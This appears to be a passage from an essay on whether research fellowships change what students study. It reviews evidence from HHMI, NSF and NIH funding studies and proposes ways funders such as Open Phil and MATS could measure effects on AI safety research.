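The best evidence that funding can change what scientists study comes from established biologists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared researchers supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute tolerates early failure and judges people on long-term success, while the NIH-funded scientists had to promise specific results and faced reviews more often.

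Azoulay and colleagues found that Howard Hughes researchers published high-impact papers at a much higher rate than NIH scientists. The Howard Hughes researchers also changed the direction of their research in ways that suggested they were trying new lines of work. To make the comparison fair, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled the Howard Hughes researchers and looked at how each group's work changed over time.

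Like the Howard Hughes model, the Open Phil fellowship gave people several years and a broad mandate, whereas a four-month programme with a required paper is closer to an NIH grant. But the Howard Hughes researchers already ran successful laboratories and knew how to choose a problem. A first-year student with the same freedom may instead work on whatever an advisor suggests. Long-term funding also encourages exploration, which will not necessarily lead a student to work on safety.

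### NSF fellows and applicants who just missed

Studies of the NSF's graduate fellowship are a closer match, because they compare winners with honourable mentions, who narrowly missed winning. In *Training across the academy*, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) followed 3,678 students who won or received honourable mentions between 1995 and 2005, from five years before the award to ten years after it.

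They matched students on the year they applied, their field, the types of university they attended, whether they had already published, their gender and their advisor's gender. Before the award, the two groups published at similar and fairly flat rates. Winning then made a modest difference:

| Outcome | Effect of winning |
|---|---|
| Completing a PhD | +2.5 percentage points |
| First job is a postdoc | +5.7 percentage points |
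| First job is an academic research post | +4.3 percentage points |
| First job is on the tenure track | No significant effect |

Winners also published more, received more citations and worked with more coauthors. They were more likely to publish with their advisor, which is reassuring for a student who fears that bringing their own money will weaken their advisor's interest.

Graddy-Reed and colleagues did not measure research topics, but they asked a random sample of students and advisors about the programme. One winner called the award "key in allowing me to choose my own research directions". Another had an unsupportive department and felt isolated. One advisor said a student's award had allowed the advisor's own research to branch out in a new direction. If a safety fellowship had that effect, other students in the advisor's group might change topics too, and a study that followed only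 fellows would miss those changes.

Bartolone and colleagues asked NSF fellows whether they had changed field. Between 4.6% and 7.8% had, depending on when they won the fellowship, and the fellowship made no significant difference. But a student who moved from image recognition to deception in language models would not count as changing field, because both topics are within computer science. The same survey found that fellows had slightly more choice of projects, which is probably more relevant to safety.

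The two studies disagree about how much the award helps people finish a PhD. Bartolone and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.44 standard deviations on earning one within ten years. If about 85% of students finish, as in the study by Graddy-Reed and colleagues, that would be roughly 16 percentage points, more than six times the 2.5 points that study found. The two studies covered overlapping but different years and matched students differently. Since careful studies of one large fellowship differ this much on degrees, which are easy to count, a single estimate of how much a fellowship changed research topics would need a lot of caution.

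*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) makes a stricter comparison, between NIH applicants whose scores were just above the level needed to win an award and those just below it. This method, called regression discontinuity, relies on the two groups being almost equally good. A postdoctoral fellowship led to about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of about 20%. An ordinary research grant also led to about one more paper, but that was an increase of only 7% because the recipients already published more.

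Most of these effects are small compared with that of the illustrative fellowship, which raised the share of students working on safety by 20 percentage points. If the effect were five points, only one of the 20 fellows would have changed topic, at a cost of $5 million. A safety fellowship could affect topics more than the NSF fellowship did, since it introduces fellows to safety researchers and may require them to study safety. But it could have a smaller effect if nearly all its fellows had already decided to work on safety.

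### A study the funders could do now

A funder could compare its fellows with the finalists it ranked just below them, who had similar records and wanted the same award. Researchers would collect both groups' papers from, say, two years before the decision to five years after. People who did not know who had won would then use a published definition to label each paper as safety research or not.

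The researchers should compare how much the fellows and the finalists each changed. Suppose safety papers rose from 40% to 80% of the fellows' output and from 35% to 65% of the finalists' output. Comparing only the later papers would suggest an effect of 15 points, but the fellows were already five points ahead. They gained 40 points and the finalists gained 30, which leaves an effect of 10 points. New students with no earlier papers are harder to include, though the researchers could use the plans in their applications instead.

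A single class would be much too small for a comparison of fellows with finalists. In 2021, Open Philanthropy had 397 applicants but profiled only five fellows. If 80% of fellows and 60% of finalists went on to work on safety, the most likely result with five people in each group would be four fellows and three finalists working on safety, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference would be statistically significant only if all five fellows and at most one finalist worked on safety, or if four fellows and no finalists did.

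The next table shows how much pooling would help, assuming the same true shares of 80% and 60%. The margins are approximate, especially for the smallest groups.

| Classes included | Fellows | Finalists | Estimated effect, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil 2021 | 5 | 5 | 20 ± 55 points |
| Open Phil 2021, three finalists per fellow | 5 | 15 | 20 ± 43 points |
| All Open Phil classes | 41 | 41 | 20 ± 19 points |
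| All Open Phil classes, three finalists per fellow | 41 | 123 | 20 ± 15 points |
| Open Phil and Buterin, three finalists per fellow | 51 | 153 | 20 ± 13 points |

The largest version would detect a 20-point effect about five times in six, but it could not reliably detect a five-point effect, which would take nearly 1,500 people in each group. Including more finalists also makes the groups less alike. Three finalists per fellow would mean the top 20 of 397 applicants in 2021 but the top 28 of about 180 in 2018, and the students near the bottom of the 2018 list may have been noticeably weaker.

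Finalists may also have found other support, such as an NSF or Buterin fellowship, or applied again. In 2026, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants to MATS had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. If many rejected students later get similar help, the comparison measures what an award adds to the other opportunities available, which is less than what it would add for students with no other support.

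A single MATS cohort is large enough to study. In 2026 MATS made about 120 offers after mentors ranked their applicants, and it waitlisted lower-ranked ones. Waitlisted applicants who never received an offer would make a good comparison group. MATS also gave applicants for empirical research a numerical score, and about 600 of them advanced to the round where mentors chose. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff for advancing should be similar, but most of those just above it probably received no offer either, so comparing the two groups would understate any effect of attending.

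A commenter on the forum post *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* suggests following the participants of several training programmes over time. That would show which programmes' alumni do more safety research, but the programmes admit different people, and the commenter acknowledges there could be many confounders. Each programme would still need to compare its participants with the applicants it rejected.

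A lottery would give more convincing evidence. A funder with five places and ten finalists it considered equally good could draw the winners at random, so that only luck separated the two groups. The funder would lose little if it could not confidently rank those ten. It would still have to pool several years of results, and some funders would dislike leaving such an expensive decision to chance.

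Coefficient Giving should still have the records from the Open Phil fellowship, and even the last class has had about four years to publish. Researchers could work from public papers and report only totals, which would protect the rejected applicants' privacy. The Future of Life Institute could do the same while it reconsiders its own programme.

The NSF publishes the names and fields of its fellowship winners and honourable mentions every year, so outside researchers could find those in machine learning and compare how many in each group went on to publish safety papers. That would show whether students with their own funding choose safety more often when they weren't selected for an interest in it.
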